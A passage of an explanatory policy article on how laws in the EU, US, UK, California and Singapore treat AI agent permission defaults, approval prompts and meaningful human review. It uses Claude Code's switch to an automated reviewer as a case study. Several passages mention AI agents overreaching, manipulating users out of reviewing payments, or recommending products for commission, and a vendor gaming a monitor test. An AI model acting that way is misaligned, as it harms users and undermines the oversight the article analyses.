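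Article 5 of the AI Act applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Since February 2025 it has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that lead people into decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. An agent that talked its user out of reviewing a dangerous payment might break this rule. A badly chosen permission setting probably wouldn't, because a settings screen may not count as a "technique" of the AI system, and most mistakes the setting lets through are too small to count as significant harm. *World Consumer Rights Day Part 1*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, suggests the ban could cover some addictive design, so its limits aren't settled.

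In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) works mostly case by case, using a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Two settlements show what this can mean for defaults:

- **Epic Games (2022):** The maker of the game *Fortnite* agreed to pay $245 million over button layouts that led players to buy things by accident. A separate settlement on children's privacy made it turn off voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers.
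- **Amazon (2025):** The company agreed to pay $2.5 billion over claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made cancelling hard. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime.

The Epic settlement shows that a US regulator can secure a protective default without a specific law requiring one. But the FTC would probably have trouble using the same approach against a permission setting that a company announced and users can change with a keystroke, because the company could argue that users can easily avoid any harm. The FTC would have a better case against an agent that spent money under a setting users didn't know about.

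### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It is not yet law. The European Parliament and the national governments haven't taken positions on it, and its rules would apply only 12 months after the final text comes into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

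Article 26 of the proposal covers software that can make contracts for a consumer. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that the consumer would have to choose one of three settings on first use:

| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Confirm every contract | The agent finds a new kettle and waits for approval |
| Confirm some contracts | The agent asks only if the kettle costs more than $50 |
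| Confirm nothing | The agent buys the kettle |

According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, consumers could change their choice at any time, and the company would have to give them a lasting record of it. Any request for confirmation would have to show basic information, including the price and the seller. This would address one of the worst faults of current permission prompts, which often ask for approval without showing what will happen.

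Consumers would still have to choose before seeing what the agent does, like the participants in Yan's experiment whose rules allowed more overreach. The European version, which nobody has tested, might work better because a price limit is easier to understand than a rule about "sending or publishing".

One rule would require an agent to disclose when its provider earns money for suggesting a contract or has another conflict of interest with the seller, and to ask for confirmation even if the consumer had chosen "confirm nothing". If a consumer with that setting made 20 purchases a month through an agent whose provider earned commission on 15 of them, they would get 15 requests a month. With an agent funded only by subscriptions, they would get none.

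An agent that earns commission has a reason to recommend the wrong product. Requiring disclosure addresses this danger and gives companies a financial reason to avoid conflicts of interest. But if most shopping agents depend on commission, users who asked not to be interrupted will be interrupted anyway, and may learn to click through the disclosures.

The proposal would also extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from online platforms to every business with an online interface for consumers. Dolejš reports that the proposal lists ten dark patterns that would always be illegal, such as making a refusal look like a mistake or a highlighted option look like the only one. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that a separate article would ban interface designs that undermine the new duties. A company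 that presented the three settings but steered everyone towards "confirm nothing" could therefore breach that article. Fines for the most widespread violations could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

The Commission was more cautious about requiring protective defaults. It would have games switch off virtual currencies by default for minors. It considered having addictive features such as autoplay off by default for everyone, but settled largely on giving users an off switch, as Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) explains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. Its reasons included disruption to business models and to consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that relying on an off switch leaves people to protect themselves from features that companies design and test to hold their attention.

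Article 26 would mostly not apply to Claude Code, because writing code doesn't normally involve making contracts and EU law doesn't treat people as consumers when they act for their work. It might apply if a hobbyist asked the agent to sign up for paid web hosting. It would not apply to the shop's refund assistant, because that assistant acts for the shop.

### When a click counts as human involvement

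Some laws treat a decision differently if a person took part in it, so regulators have had to say what taking part means. California's definition is the most useful for judging a review screen. Its privacy regulations, which businesses using automated decisions must follow from 1 January 2027, set three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must:

1. know how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision
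2. review and analyse that output and any other relevant information
3. have the authority to make or change the decision.

The rules cover significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. If nobody meets the three conditions, the business generally must tell people about the automated system in advance and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. A recruiter who clicks "confirm" on "reject, score 41" without looking at the application fails the second condition.

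Businesses can avoid those duties by having a suitable person review each decision. That may lead some to improve their review screens and others to claim that a quick click counts as analysis. The regulations don't set a minimum review time per case or a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch.

UK law leaves "meaningful human involvement" mostly undefined. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it involved no meaningful human involvement. When assessing this, organisations must consider how far profiling determined the result, and ministers can make regulations about which cases count as meaningful involvement. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, says in its guidance that reviewers must do more than rubber-stamp a recommendation and must have the authority and competence to go against it.

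In October 2026, the ICO and three other British regulators published a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. It also describes the regulators' current work and their plans to cooperate.

A decision may legally count as automated even if a person has the final say. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores that the German company SCHUFA supplied to lenders. It held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This fits the evidence from Anthropic's trial with data analysts, where the agent had most of its influence before anyone made the final recommendation.

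Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, deals most directly with approval prompts. It recommends that organisations define checkpoints where an agent needs a person's approval, particularly for unusual behaviour and for high-stakes or irreversible actions such as deleting data or making payments. Under this approach, the kettle refund would need approval but looking up the order would not.

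The framework also notes that people tire of alerts and come to trust a system that has worked well before. It advises organisations to make requests short and easy to understand, train reviewers to recognise common failures, and audit whether the oversight still works. An audit could reveal that a trained reviewer with full authority has stopped reading requests, a problem the other rules might miss.

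### Five possible standards

A regulator could go further by requiring a particular default, regulating how people choose a setting, or measuring the results. The table compares five such standards.

| Standard | What it would require | Who proposes it | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | The agent starts in a mode that requests approval | Singapore's framework, for important actions only; none of the bodies above for every action | The AI Act's two-person check on face-recognition matches |
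| Active choice | The user picks a setting, with none preselected | The European Commission, for agents that make contracts for consumers | EU rules against pre-ticked boxes |
| Equal ease | Switching to more checking is as easy as switching to less | Strahilevitz, for consumer interfaces in general | The GDPR's rule that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it |
| Minimum catch rate | The product stops a set share of dangerous actions in a test | None of the bodies above | Fake threats on airport X-ray screens |
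| Published usage data | The company reports how people use the settings and what gets through | None of the bodies above, for permission settings | Reports on content moderation under the Digital Services Act |

The last two have precedents outside AI assistants. European aviation rules provide for software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags so airports can assess their screeners. The Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their automated content moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate.

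California privacy law already requires "symmetry in choice", meaning that the more private option can't take longer or be harder to use than the less private one. In 2025, the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because its cookie tool required two steps to refuse advertising cookies but only one to accept them.

### Applying the standards to Claude Code

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced manual approval with an automated reviewer as the default for most individual users of Claude Code. Whether the change passes depends on which of the five standards is used. The table uses an arbitrary minimum catch rate of 80%.

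| Standard | Old default: manual approval | New default: automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | Passes | Fails |
| Active choice | Fails | Fails |
| Equal ease | Mixed | Mixed |
| Catch at least 80% | Fails | Passes one test; uncertain in another |
| Published usage data | Partly passes | Partly passes |

Auto mode, the new default, fails the "ask first" rule because a second AI model, not the user, reviews most of the actions that used to trigger a prompt. A narrower rule, closer to Singapore's, would require approval only for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Auto mode would come closer to passing, since it still asks the user about a few extreme actions, such as deleting the whole home folder. But it would probably still fail, because the second model reviews changes to production systems unless someone has set a rule or switched modes.

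An active choice standard would require users to pick the starting mode themselves. Both defaults fail it because Anthropic picked the mode each time. Active choice would have let people who valued the old prompts keep them, but beginners would have had to choose between modes they had never used.

Whether the two defaults meet an equal-ease standard depends on what a regulator counts. Both pass if it counts only the steps needed to switch modes in the terminal. Both fail Strahilevitz's version, which also counts invitations and reminders, because Claude Code mostly invited users to choose fewer prompts.

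A **minimum catch rate** would give the opposite result from the ask-first rule. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated reviewer stopped 89%. With a minimum of 80%, the old default of asking the user would clearly fail and the new default of automated review would pass. With a minimum of 90%, the new default's result would be too close to call.

The reviewer's 83% on real overreaching actions is less certain, because it rests on only 52 cases. To show that a true rate of 83% was above 80%, Anthropic would need a margin of error of about three points:

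1.96² × 0.83 × 0.17 / 0.03² ≈ 600 cases

A rule that sets a minimum catch rate would also need to limit false alarms. Someone other than the vendor would have to write the test and keep it secret, because otherwise the vendor could train its reviewer on it. The regulator would have to decide whether to count everything the whole product catches or only what its users catch. If only users' catches counted, auto mode would score poorly however good its reviewer was.

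Anthropic did unusually well at publishing usage data. It released the approval rate, the share of users with broad permission rules and the reviewer's misses, including unflattering figures. But it chose what to publish, and an article written before the switch couldn't include how many users would switch back. A permanent reporting duty could require that figure, along with how often the reviewer blocks actions and how often users overrule it. This would help outsiders find bad defaults, though it wouldn't make those defaults illegal.

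The ask-first and catch-rate requirements conflict most sharply. A regulator enforcing the ask-first rule would have told Anthropic to keep its old prompts, while one enforcing an 80% catch rate would have told it to replace them months before it did, even for careful users who were better off with the old prompts.

### Would mandatory prompts only produce more clicks?

The usual objection to an ask-first rule is that people would click through the prompts without checking. Anthropic argues similarly in its study of agent autonomy that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Results from Anthropic's testers and the history of cookie banners both support this objection.

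Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, warns that one of the Digital Fairness Act's rules could become the new cookie banner. Domínguez de Olazábal, another critic of the Act, fears that too many confusing controls will frustrate people, and that companies will then use this frustration to argue for weaker rules. A protective default would avoid this problem for addictive features, because users see no prompt when autoplay starts switched off, but for agents the protective default causes the prompts.

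Unread prompts can also create false confidence. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an expert named Walter complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea" and stop worrying once a person is involved. If the law required the prompts, a company could also point to its compliance after an accident.

The objection is strong against a rule that covers every action, but weaker against one that covers a few. Chrome and Firefox users heeded most malware warnings, which were rare and usually right. A rule could also specify what a prompt must show, as the European proposal does with the price and the seller. Under that proposal, people who don't want to confirm purchases could turn off most of the requests.

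Laws that require meaningful human involvement don't accept a reviewer's click as proof that the reviewer checked the decision. A regulator enforcing them could start with the logs. If a lender's reviewer confirms 900 automated rejections in a six-hour shift, that is 24 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to open an application and read it. A longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer checked, because someone who takes two minutes may have spent them doing something else. To find out, the regulator would have to look at which mistakes the reviewer missed, or have the lender plant some and see whether the reviewer catches them.
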